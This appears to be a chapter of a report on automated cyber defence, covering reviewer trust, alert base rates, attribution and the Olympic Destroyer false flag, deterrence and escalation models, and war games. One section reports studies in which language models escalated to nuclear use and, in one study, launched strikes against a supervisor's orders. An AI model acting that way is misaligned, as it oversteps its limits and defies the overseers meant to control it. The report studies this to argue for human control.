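Dotterrer and colleagues say that operators lack trust in AI agents because they cannot see how the agents make decisions. If so, explanations should increase trust, but this is an improvement only if reviewers trust the system more when it is right and less when it is wrong.

Suppose a persuasive explanation makes reviewers more willing to approve every proposal. The table below uses the earlier example of freezing all accounts, in which 80% of alerts are true. The approval rates are invented, and the losses come from the expected-loss calculation.

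| Measure | Without an explanation | With a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct proposals approved | 90% | 98% |
| Wrong proposals approved | 20% | 50% |
| All decisions that are correct | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Expected loss | $520,030 | $692,030 |

Reviewers would agree with the system more often and probably report more trust in it. Their overall accuracy would also rise slightly. But the expected loss would be a third higher, because wrongly freezing every account does so much damage. An organisation that measured only trust or average accuracy would conclude that the explanation had helped.

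Earlier experiments cited by Liu and Gao found that explanations can make people rely too much on an AI system, but reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. If an analyst can confirm three facts in two minutes, while a fresh investigation would take twenty, she has a good reason to check. If the explanation is only a paragraph of general reasoning, checking it may take as long as the investigation. With a queue of requests waiting, she is likely to accept it without checking, and a well-written paragraph can make this automation bias worse.

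Each claim in an explanation should link to the original record, such as the log entry or the calendar page. The record should come from a source that neither the system nor the suspected intruder can change. The link has to open inside the program the analyst already uses. The 2026 survey lists weak integration with existing tools among the main barriers to using explanations, along with delays during live investigations and formats that do not match the concepts analysts work with.

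An analyst who checks an explanation's claims can catch false statements but may miss omissions. She could check every line of the poor explanation for the file server, find it accurate, and still isolate the server during a migration. A separate program should therefore search for innocent causes before the request reaches her, and the request should list what the program found and what it could not check. C-MADF's Red policy has a similar purpose, but the analyst could verify facts from tickets and staff schedules more easily than a policy's preference.

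Where reviewers decide before they see the system's advice, the interface should also hold back the reasons for the proposed action.

An organisation can test explanations during its shadow-mode trials of the approval step by showing them to one group of analysts and only the records to a comparable group. Some of the explanations should contain a false claim or leave out an important fact, because reviewers will meet such explanations in real work. For each kind of action, the organisation should count wrong approvals, wrong refusals and minutes spent. If an explanation makes reviewers approve more wrong actions, and does not save enough time or prevent enough wrong refusals to compensate, the organisation should show them only the records.

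## Acting when the cause of an alert is uncertain

A reviewer can check every fact in a request and still not know what caused the alert, and the system often has to act before anyone finds out. How much this uncertainty matters depends on the action, but most containment requires less knowledge about the cause than people tend to assume.

### Four questions

"Who is attacking us?" combines four questions: whether this is an attack, which machine it is coming from, who controls that machine, and who is answerable for what the machine did. Attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for an attack, depends on the last two.

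Investigators can correctly trace where an intrusion came from and still blame the wrong party. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts a case from 1998, when someone stole data from American military computers while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Defense Department investigators traced the intrusions to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

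Defenders can also answer the first question wrongly. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian attack. Even the organisation behind an attack may not know the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 intrusion four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source.

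| Action | What the organisation needs to know first |
|---|---|
| Isolate its own file server | Whether this is probably an attack |
| Block an outside address | Also which machine the traffic really comes from |
| Ask a hosting company to shut down a server | The same, with records the hosting company can check |
| Report a named person to the police as the attacker | Also who controlled the machine |
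| Accuse a foreign government, or act against its systems | Also whether that government is answerable |

Knowing who is behind an attack can still help with containment, because analysts who recognise a ransomware group may know which machines it usually targets next. But the file server needs isolating whichever group is responsible.

### How few alerts are real

Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 10 are malicious. A detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest. On average it raises 9.9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so the chance that any one alert is real is

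*P*(attack | alert) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 100) ≈ 9%

Most of the alerts from even a very accurate detector can be false, because harmless events are so common that a tiny error rate produces more false alerts than real ones. Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the example of a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. A detector that missed nothing would still have to wrongly flag no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that detectors could achieve so low a rate, and expected staff to learn to ignore the alarms. He acknowledged that his figures were assumptions, but the argument holds wherever attacks are rare.

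In the first example, reducing false alarms would raise the share of alerts that are real far more than catching more attacks would. If the detector caught all 10 malicious events, that share would rise from 9.0% to 9.1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth would raise it to about 50%.

Requiring a second sign of attack can do even better. Suppose this sign accompanies 90% of detected attacks but only 1% of false alarms. Requiring both signs leaves about nine real alerts and one false one a day, so about 90% are real, but it misses about one more malicious event. The calculation fails if both signs have the same innocent cause. For example, a migration that compresses files can rename many of them and make their contents look random.

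How certain the system has to be depends on the action. With the earlier cost figures, isolating a laptop at once was cheaper than waiting for review even if only one alert in 70 was real, so a 9% chance that an alert is real is enough. The company would still isolate about 100 uncompromised laptops a day, which is a good reason to look for a second sign of compromise first if that takes only seconds.

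Freezing every account at once made sense only when the probability of an attack was above about 94%. To raise that probability from 9% to 94%, the system needs further evidence that is roughly 150 times as common in attacks as in false alarms. The second sign above is 90 times as common, so it is not enough.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative. Waiting is more suitable for a suspicious login than for ransomware that is already running.

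### How attackers exploit the defence

These error rates apply to a detector that nobody is trying to fool. Axelsson already expected intruders to attack detection systems themselves as more organisations installed them. An adaptive defence gives intruders more to exploit because it acts on alerts as well as raising them.

An attacker can make the defence block legitimate users. The sender of some kinds of internet traffic can forge the source address. If hostile-looking traffic appears to come from a company's customers, the system may block them, and the attacker has caused an outage without breaking into anything. The system should therefore treat an address as the real source only after a two-way exchange, which a forger usually cannot complete because the replies go to somebody else. It also needs a list of addresses that it must not block without approval, such as the payroll provider's.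 Neither measure establishes who controls a machine, and a hijacked computer can still complete the exchange.

An intruder can also change activity slowly to mistrain a system that keeps learning. If the number of renamed files grows by 5% a week, a detector that compares each week with the last measures only a 5% change, but after a year the number is more than 12 times as high. Comparing current activity with a baseline from many months ago would expose the growth, and a cap on renamed files that the system cannot learn to raise would limit the damage.

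If the detector learns from reviewers' decisions, each alert they dismiss makes it less sensitive to similar ones. An intruder who sets off many harmless alerts can therefore get reviewers to retrain it without meaning to. Staff also get used to false alarms. Axelsson mentions old advice to get past burglar alarms in the daytime, when frequent false alarms have made the guards careless.

The third method is to plant evidence that points to someone else. Inside a company, an intruder might use a colleague's account so that the system freezes the colleague's access. In attacks between states, the attackers may copy another group's code or use computers in another country, a tactic known as a false flag.

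A human reviewer helps when she can get evidence that the intruder could not have faked. She can phone the customer whose address seems to be attacking the company, or ask a colleague whether he is at his desk. If she only rereads the logs that misled the system, she is likely to be misled too, and her approval will make a bad decision look better supported than it is.

### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disrupted thousands of computers that supported the Games. Part of the malware, later named Olympic Destroyer by researchers, deleted backup copies and overwrote files in shared folders. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) described many leads but no conclusive attribution. The malware's code resembled that of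 several unrelated groups, possibly because someone wanted to confuse investigators.

The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea. Microsoft's programming tools leave a hidden record called the Rich header in most programs they build. It lists the program's components. The header in the file-wiping part of Olympic Destroyer was identical to one in older Lazarus malware. According to Kaspersky Lab's *The Olympic False Flag*, the header matched no other file, clean or malicious, known to the Russian security company.

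Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe. The header listed components typical of Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft tool from the late 1990s. But the program contained startup code that only the 2010 version produces, and referred to a Windows file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. Somebody had copied the header from Lazarus malware. The researchers also found a second version of the wiper with a header that looked genuine. This version had apparently been compiled in a hurry just after the attack.

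Kaspersky's accounts differ on how far the forgery fooled its own staff. According to its technical blog, Securelist, the match seemed too good to be true from the beginning, and the team held back from naming anyone. According to the company's announcement, researchers provisionally concluded from the match and other similarities that Lazarus was responsible. They re-examined the header because the attackers' methods and apparent motives at an affected site in South Korea did not fit Lazarus. In both accounts, the researchers needed evidence from outside the header to judge whether it was genuine.

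Exposing the forgery publicly took about a month and removed a reason to blame North Korea, but identifying the culprit took other evidence. In 2018, American officials blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and said it had used North Korean internet addresses, according to a press report that Baliga and colleagues cite. A researcher at the security firm FireEye later followed a chain of internet addresses from the Olympic attackers to an operation against the 2016 US election, according to Slashdot's *How the 2018 Olympic Cyberattack Was Traced To Russian Hackers*. A US grand jury indicted six GRU officers on 15 October 2020, 32 months after the attack, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). Britain also publicly blamed the GRU, as Stejskal and Faix note in *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*. The charges have not been proved in court,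 so the attribution rests on the agreement between two governments and independent technical work.

In Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*, the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk said that attribution was "not just difficult, it's getting impossible". The later indictment suggests this was too pessimistic, but attribution that takes months is no use to a system that has to act in seconds. A hotel in Pyeongchang whose files were disappearing could isolate its servers without knowing who was behind the attack.

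### When better information weakens deterrence

Governments want attribution partly because they hope to deter attacks by threatening to retaliate. Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of deterrence when the defender is often unsure whom to punish.

The model has one defender and several possible attackers. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets an opportunity to attack. Attacker *i* gains *x<sub>i</sub>* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against him. The defender then sees a signal, which stands for all her evidence about whether an attack happened and who was behind it. The signal may be a false alarm, may fail to show an attack, or may point to the wrong attacker. Being attacked costs her *K*. She gains *y<sub>i</sub>* from retaliating against *i* if he is guilty, but pays an extra 1 if he is innocent, so she retaliates only if

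*P*(*i* is guilty | signal) > 1 − *y<sub>i</sub>*

If *y<sub>i</sub>* is 0.25, for example, she has to be at least 75% sure. The attacker goes ahead if *x<sub>i</sub>* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises his chance of suffering retaliation. He risks retaliation even if he does nothing, because the defender may blame him for a false alarm or for somebody else's attack.

The model's main result is that each attacker's aggression encourages the others. If one state attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every attack and suspects the other states less. The others can then attack at lower risk, so they attack more too. This escalation is limited because each attacker's risk depends on how suspicious it looks relative to the rest, and the model has only one equilibrium. An extension of the model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate states that are already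 aggressive and whose attacks are easy to detect and identify. Olympic Destroyer fits this prediction because it imitated North Korea, which already had a reputation for cyberattacks.

Better information often strengthens deterrence. It does so when the defender has fewer false alarms, or detects more attacks without becoming worse at identifying who carried them out. But it can weaken deterrence in two situations.

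Detecting more attacks can lead to more attacks if the defender cannot tell whose they are. Suppose two rivals threaten a defender who retaliates only when she is at least 75% sure who attacked. At first she misses a third of the first rival's attacks. She then improves her detection and catches them all, but the newly detected attacks look like the second rival's work. Attacks that seem to come from the second rival are now too ambiguous to punish, so the second rival attacks more. This makes her less sure about attacks that seem to come from the first. In the new equilibrium she never retaliates, and both rivals attack at every opportunity. Before the improvement, the first attacked 80% of the time and the second 50%.

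The second is when she refines evidence that was already good enough to act on. Take a single attacker with *x* = 1/3 and a defender with *y* = 1/2, who retaliates if she is more than 50% sure. An attack produces a warning three quarters of the time, and so does a quiet day a quarter of the time. In equilibrium, the attacker attacks just often enough to leave her undecided after a warning. If he attacks with probability *p*, this means

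0.75*p* / (0.75*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*)) = 0.5, so *p* = 1/4

Now suppose the defender learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of his attacks. Ordinary warnings, without the code, now follow only half of his attacks. They are weaker evidence that he attacked, because a real attack might well have contained the code. Replacing 0.75 with 0.5 in the equation gives *p* = 1/3. He attacks more often because she is now more reluctant to act on an ordinary warning, and certain punishment for a quarter of his attacks is not enough to deter him.

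The defender can avoid some of this by committing to a policy in advance. Under the best such policy, each attacker attacks less often or equally often. The defender retaliates more after some signals but may retaliate less after ambiguous ones. In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) likewise recommended that the US government retaliate aggressively when the origin of an attack is clear and show restraint when it isn't.

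Automating retaliation is one way for a defender to commit to it, since software can carry out the policy without a further human decision, but the policy is only as good as the defender's estimates of how often each attacker produces each kind of evidence. In the model, the defender knows these probabilities and so do the attackers. Nobody has such figures for a new kind of attack, or for an attacker who has just started forging headers. The results are also mathematical, and the historical cases that Baliga and colleagues give illustrate them but don't test them.

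For a company, the more useful implication is that ordinary containment can reduce attacks even if the company doesn't know who the attacker is. Isolating a server quickly reduces what an attacker can gain from it. In the model, an attacker who stands to gain less attacks less. The others then attack no more than before, and may attack less, because they lose some of their cover.

### What international law requires

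Governments also need attribution for legal reasons. In *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, Haataja (2024) explains that a state may lawfully use autonomous cyber tools whose effects stay within its own territory. If the effects reach another state, they may violate that state's sovereignty or, in serious cases, amount to an unlawful use of force. Governments still disagree about where these thresholds lie.

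A state that causes such effects needs a legal justification. One possible justification is that the act is a countermeasure, a normally unlawful act taken against a state that has broken international law, to make it stop or repair the damage. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are widely cited but not a treaty, set out the conditions. The original attack must be attributable to the target state, and the location of a server there is not enough to show this. An attack is attributable if, for example, the state's intelligence officers carried it out, or hackers acted on the state's instructions or under its control.

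This condition exists because a countermeasure is lawful only against the state that did wrong. If investigators had believed the forged header in Olympic Destroyer and their government had disabled a North Korean network in response, the countermeasure would have been unlawful even though the mistake was honest. Countermeasures must also be proportionate and stop short of force. The injured state normally has to call on the other state to comply first, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights. A private company has no right to take countermeasures on its own account.

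A separate plea, necessity, lets a state break an obligation when this is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It does not depend on anyone's guilt, so a state could in principle rely on it when the attacker is unknown or is a criminal gang. The conditions are stricter in other ways because the state affected by the action may be innocent. The action must not seriously harm an essential interest of that state, and a government that contributed to the emergency cannot rely on the plea. Necessity would not justify disabling a server abroad to save a hospital's systems if the government could save them by disconnecting them.

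A system that responds automatically can rarely establish any of this. Haataja concludes that a system which strikes back abroad would have to make complex legal and factual assessments, based partly on non-technical information. Logs may show where traffic came from, but probably not whether a hacker was following a government's orders or whether diplomats could have stopped him instead. A system can check conditions people set beforehand, but a person has to decide whether the plea applies.

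The fourth question also applies to the defence's own actions. Haataja treats an autonomous program as a tool of the people who use it, which makes it hard for a state to blame the software. Yazdinejad and colleagues point out that private companies will run most of these defences, while United Nations norms deal mainly with conduct attributable to states. If such a defence disrupts a network abroad, those norms do not make clear who is answerable. The company that runs it should therefore at least record who authorised that kind of action.

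### Matching the evidence to the reach of an action

A workable rule is that the wider an action's effects, the more of the four questions the organisation must answer, and the less it may rely on evidence the attacker could have written. An action that affects one account for a few minutes needs only a plausible alert. Isolating a shared server needs a second sign with a different possible cause. Anything that affects outsiders also needs a verified source, and a person must approve any step that treats someone as guilty.

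The first alert on the file server comes at two in the morning. It may have only a 9% chance of being real, but that is enough for the system to limit the account to 50 renames a minute. The contents of the files also look random, but the system does not count this as a second sign because a migration could explain it. The analyst phones the records department, learns that nobody there is migrating anything, and approves the isolation. If somebody had been, she would have lifted the limit, and the false alarm would have briefly delayed the department's work.

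Meanwhile, a company computer has been sending documents to a server abroad. The two machines have sent data to each other, so the server's address is not forged, and no supplier uses it. The firewall blocks the address for an hour. In the morning, a member of staff checks the records and sends them to the hosting company, without claiming that the server's owner is the thief. The ransom note carries the name of a well-known gang, and comments in the code are in Russian. Anyone could have written either, so the company passes them to the police but does not base any action of its own on them.

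The rule works less well if the malware wipes the server in two minutes, while the analyst is still on the phone. A company that fears this can let the system isolate certain servers on a single alert, provided it has tested how to restore them and accepts that most of these isolations will be mistakes. It can accept weaker evidence because a mistake damages only its own network, so the same urgency does not justify acting against the server abroad.

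## Preventing automatic responses from escalating a conflict

A defence whose actions affect other people's networks may provoke a response, which may provoke another. This is escalation, in which a conflict grows in severity or scope because each side responds to the other. If software chooses the responses, the conflict can grow considerably before any person has decided to escalate it.

### How escalation starts

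Automatic responses can escalate a conflict most directly when two systems respond to each other. Suppose state A's defence detects an intrusion from a server in state B and floods that server with traffic. B's defence detects the flood and floods A's network harder. Both systems work as designed, yet neither government has chosen a confrontation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear that AI will lead to "flash wars". The term echoes the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms helped to erase about a trillion dollars in share value within minutes.

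The other side may also mistake a defensive probe for preparation to attack. If A's system scans B's server to find out what the intruder is running there, B's defenders see the kind of scan that often comes before a break-in.

A response can also affect people outside the dispute. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that if containment in one country's power grid disrupts a neighbouring system, the neighbour may regard the disruption as hostile. The Hoover Institution gives the example of a cyberattack on a railway that carries both troops and refugees. It adds that criminals, militias and hacker groups now take part in such conflicts, which makes it easier to retaliate against the wrong party.

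Finally, automatic responses can be too fast to leave time for talks. A government may need hours to find out whether an outage was deliberate and to ask the other side about it. If the two sides' systems respond to each other every minute, they may have caused worse problems than the outage by then.

A conflict between a company and a criminal is usually easier to keep from escalating, because the criminal wants money and the company generally has no right to strike back. The criminal may respond to containment by publishing stolen documents, but he may also move on to an easier victim. The company's own response is often the greater danger. If the intruder moves each time the defence blocks him, the defence may isolate an account, then a server, then a whole site, doing the company more damage at each step.

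States can respond to a cyberattack with sanctions or military force, and no police can make them stop. They may also fear that ignoring one attack will invite the next. A company can be drawn into a conflict involving states if it runs a power grid, or if an attacker it assumed was a criminal works for a government.

### A model of the exchange

Suppose B attacks A with a severity of 100 on some scale of harm. A answers with 1.2 times the severity it received, and B answers with 0.9 times. A's first answer is therefore 120 and B's reply is 108, so one full exchange multiplies the severity by 1.08. If A's response ratio is *a* and B's is *b*, the severity after *n* exchanges is

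*S<sub>n</sub>* = *S*<sub>0</sub>(*ab*)<sup>*n*</sup>

The conflict grows if *ab* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. At 1.08, the severity of the attacks doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.08 exchanges, or about nine. This takes nine days at one exchange a day and nine minutes at one a minute. At the faster rate, the attacks are ten times as severe after half an hour. B always answers with less than it received, so it may believe that it is the restrained side.

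| A's response ratio | Growth per exchange | Severity after 10 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.08 | 216 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 90 |
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 0.7, but B thinks each answer is 60% more severe than it is | 1.008 | 108 |

Capping A's ratio at 0.7 makes the exchange die out even though B changes nothing. The cap fails if B overestimates A's responses enough, as in the last row, or if B is more aggressive. For example, if *b* is 1.5, the product is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, so the conflict grows.

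A cap on absolute severity prevents a catastrophe but does not by itself end the conflict. If A may never answer with more than 150, the exchange climbs until A's answers are at 150 and B's at 135, and it can then stay there indefinitely.

Human approval slows the exchange but doesn't by itself change the product. If reviewers take a day over each response but approve them all, severity still doubles in nine exchanges. If they instead match each response to the severity of the attack, A's ratio falls to 1, the product is 0.9, and the conflict fades. The delay can also help if governments use it to talk.

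The model leaves out a great deal. Cyberattacks do not fit on one scale, and a single death may abruptly change a government's response. Either side may run out of tools, lose interest or decide to stop. The model also omits accidents, third parties and the two sides' aims. Its ratios are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure. Still, it shows that a small difference in responses can determine whether a conflict fades or grows.

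### What people do in war games

War games offer some evidence of how people respond. The Council on Foreign Relations published an analysis of six games held between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched offensive cyber operations only after destructive attacks with conventional weapons. Players were more willing to put nuclear forces on alert than to launch a cyberattack, and repeatedly gave fear of escalation as the reason.

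A much larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), found less restraint in a game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. An equally strong neighbour seized a disputed region in the first scenario and invaded in the second. The researchers randomly assigned some teams an "exploit" that could disable the neighbour's nuclear command system. They told some teams that their own command system had a similar vulnerability.

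No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9% did, and all of them had an exploit.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

The nuclear figures come from about ten teams at most, so the difference between 21% and 11% may mean little. The pattern in the use of exploits is clearer. In the second scenario, 82% of the exploit-only teams used their exploit, and just over 30% of the teams without one wrote one into their plans. Many players considered using an exploit less escalatory, but the neighbour might have disagreed, since disabling a nuclear command system could easily look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

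Vulnerability mostly made players more cautious, but some teams responded by authorising lower-ranking commanders to launch nuclear weapons, or by automating the launch, to make sure they could still retaliate. An organisation therefore can't assume that people will keep themselves in the loop under pressure. It should decide before a crisis which decisions nobody may automate.

The teams had no live opponent, and nothing they did in the first scenario affected the second. The game therefore measured what people plan to do in a given crisis, but not how they respond when an adversary reacts to their moves.

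A wargame by the research organisation RAND, published in 2020 as *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, did include such an exchange. It was set in a future conflict in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. According to Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American side. After the blockade failed, Chinese forces tried to keep civilian ships in port and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. Japan and the United States sent anti-submarine forces, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The allies then sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths, and China fired missiles at their fleet.

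RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding seems to have mattered at least as much. The Americans could not tell what the blockade was for, and attacking uncrewed craft seemed less serious than attacking people.

RAND also compared how the two sides divided work between people and machines. Escalation looked least likely when people made the decisions and machines were at the front, as was mostly true of Japan and the United States, and most likely when these roles were reversed. However, these more cautious allies lost the initiative, and when they withdrew their ships, China declared victory. The players also changed how autonomous their systems were to signal resolve, so a rival may take such a change as a message even if nobody meant it as one.

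The outcome of a single game depends heavily on who plays, so RAND's game cannot show how often such a conflict would escalate. Yuna Wong, its lead author, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that a good game raises questions about what happened and leads to unexpected insights. One such insight, from the game's blockade, is that a small action can be dangerous if the other side cannot explain it.

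Survey experiments are cheaper than war games and can include more people, but the two may give different results. *Evidence of the unthinkable* used both to study nuclear weapons with specially tailored effects. The presence of these weapons made escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game. People may be more cautious in a game because they have to play on with the consequences of their choices, though the two methods also differ in other ways.

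### What language models do

Some adaptive defences now use language models, so how these models behave in such games matters too. The first experiments, from 2024, tested models that are now obsolete. In one, Rivera and colleagues found that all five models initially escalated to some degree. Another, *Human vs. Machine*, compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China.

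More recently, in *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

The models never chose any of the eight available concessions, even when they were losing. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games. When one side took a nuclear-level action, which could be only a threat, the opponent de-escalated 25% of the time.

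The game also included accidents, in which the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more severe action and told only the model that had made the choice. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 twice reached all-out nuclear war because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. An automatic defence that malfunctions would create the same problem, because the other side would see the action but not its cause.

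GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, its median peak was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Teams should still test a model's restraint under time pressure, because a model that seems passive without a deadline may behave very differently with one.

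These results are not comparable with the 9% of human teams that used nuclear weapons, because the human teams wrote one plan for each scenario, while the models fought an opponent for up to 40 turns and could win or lose.

Elbaum and Panter (2025) are more optimistic in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. They repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Eight copies of the model each played a different country for 14 simulated days, and each action received a score from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They ran each version of the game ten times.

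| Change to the model's settings or instructions | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Less randomness in its output | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asked to consider risks and rewards first | 4.61 | 28% |
| Asked to consider de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, lowering the score by 8%. Elbaum and Panter argue that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature if such simple changes work. The changes reduced escalation but did not eliminate it in any version. The experiment also did not measure whether the countries achieved their other aims, so we can't tell what they gave up through restraint.

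Models differ in how readily they escalate. Elbaum and Panter describe a 2025 benchmark by Jensen and colleagues in which Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a second 2025 study, which tested 12 models. In that study, better reasoning did not reduce the risk, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Replacing the model in a cyber defence may therefore change how the system responds to provocation, even if everything else stays the same.

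In these experiments, language models played countries and could choose war, whereas a network defence behind a gateway can only isolate, block or throttle. The results are a reason to keep language models away from decisions about retaliation, but they provide little evidence of how a model would contain ransomware.

### The record of restraint

Real cyber conflict is less alarming than the games. Just Security notes that decades of offensive cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation. According to *De-escalation Pathways and Disruptive Technology*, the most powerful states avoided cyber operations with physical consequences even when they faced conventional war. Schneider and colleagues cite case studies, experiments and war games that found little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent.

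One explanation is that cyber operations give rival states an outlet and options short of war, as Jensen and Valeriano (2019) describe in *What Do We Know about Cyber Escalation*. Governments may also hesitate to use a cyber weapon when they do not know what it will do.

States keep most of their cyber operations secret. *Cyber Wargaming* points out that this limits what researchers can learn from observed cases, and that studies of whole states reveal little about how the individuals and groups within them make decisions.

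A more serious objection is that the record comes from contests run at human speed. Just Security attributes the restraint partly to human operators, who could pause, redirect or abort an operation. Official responses were also slow. The American indictment over Olympic Destroyer came 32 months after the attack, and nine exchanges at that pace would take 24 years.

Speed alone does not make a conflict grow, however. In the response-ratio model, faster exchanges make a conflict fade sooner if states usually answer with less than they received. Automation becomes dangerous if it raises the ratio, for instance by removing an officer who would have chosen not to answer at all. It is unclear how much past restraint came from such officers. If governments held back mainly because they feared war, they can write the same limits into their software, but restraint that depended on individuals hesitating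 may disappear once software makes the decisions.

Informed observers disagree about how serious the risk is. Just Security does not expect highly autonomous attackers to end the habit of restraint, but does expect more frequent attacks and less familiar failures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* lists several ways AI could make crises more dangerous, but describes the overall effect as uncertain and says experience may make people less prone to automation bias.

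### Which safeguards help

The strongest safeguard is to prohibit automatic action outside the organisation's own network. If A's defence only isolates its own machines and blocks traffic, B has no attack to respond to, and A's ratio is close to zero. Most companies give up little under this rule because the law already restricts striking back, but the rule does not prevent spillover.

A state that does let its defences act abroad needs a cap on how severely they may respond, both in absolute terms and relative to the attack. Like the cap on isolations, it should apply to recent actions combined. The gateway should enforce the cap, because a prompt like those Elbaum and Panter tested can lower the average severity of responses but cannot guarantee a maximum.

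A forced pause stops automatic responses after a set number of actions or a sudden rise in severity. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply, but no authority can impose a halt on two states, so each has to build one into its own systems. The pause should apply only to actions that affect outsiders, so that the defence can keep isolating its own machines and an attacker gains little by provoking a pause. Automatic responses should resume only when a person decides to restart them. A fixed restart time could act as a deadline, and Payne's results suggest that deadlines can make some models more aggressive.

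A contact channel lets one side explain an accident before the other responds. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for this purpose after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel is of little use to people whose systems exchange attacks every minute, so the systems must also be forced to pause. The other side also has to believe the explanation, since a deliberate attacker would also claim it was an accident. Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant logs that outsiders can check, agreed terminology, and prompt notice to neighbours whom an action may affect. These measures are sensible, but there is little direct evidence of how well they would work between automated defences.

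Rivals may refuse to adopt these measures. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a game about drones and uncrewed ships, run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China rejected or broke them. The response-ratio model partly supports this conclusion, because one side's restraint can be enough to bring the product below 1. But restraint may also put a side at a disadvantage, as when the allies lost the initiative in RAND's game, and a government has to weigh that against the danger of a larger war.

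A person should also decide before an action affects a new party, because that is when a conflict grows in scope. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose a rule that combines this with other reasons to refer a decision to a person:

*t* > *T* or confidence < *τ<sub>C</sub>* or risk > *τ<sub>R</sub>* or externality > *τ<sub>X</sub>*

Here *t* is how long the system has acted alone, *T* is its time limit, and externality is the effect on outsiders. If any of the four conditions holds, the system requests authorisation or continues with reduced authority. The paper gives no values for the thresholds. An organisation could set *τ<sub>X</sub>* at zero for any party not already involved. This would add few requests, because most containment affects nobody new.

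When the system refers a decision to a person, that person needs the authority to make it. An analyst can judge whether to cut off a supplier, but a power company should consult the government before it disrupts a grid in another country. The system also cannot ask for approval of an effect it did not foresee, so if a neighbour reports a disruption, the company should treat the report as a reason to pause every action that might have caused it, even if its own screens show nothing wrong.

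## Stopping and undoing automatic actions

A supervisor who hears that a defence has disrupted somebody's work must be able to stop the defence before she knows why it acted. A human on the loop needs a signal that something is wrong, the authority to act on it, a halt that works even if part of the network is down, and a rollback procedure that staff have practised.

### What a supervisor needs

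The signal to stop or undo an automatic action should come from outside the defence. For example, if the defence isolates a file server to stop files being renamed, it detects that the renaming has stopped, which looks like success. A separate program that opens a test document on the server every minute would report a failure straight away. A jump in the number of isolations or in calls to the help desk is also a warning.

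The analyst on call should be able to halt the system without first finding a manager or the team that runs it. She is less likely to hesitate if the organisation has agreed beforehand not to penalise a reasonable halt that turns out to be unnecessary.

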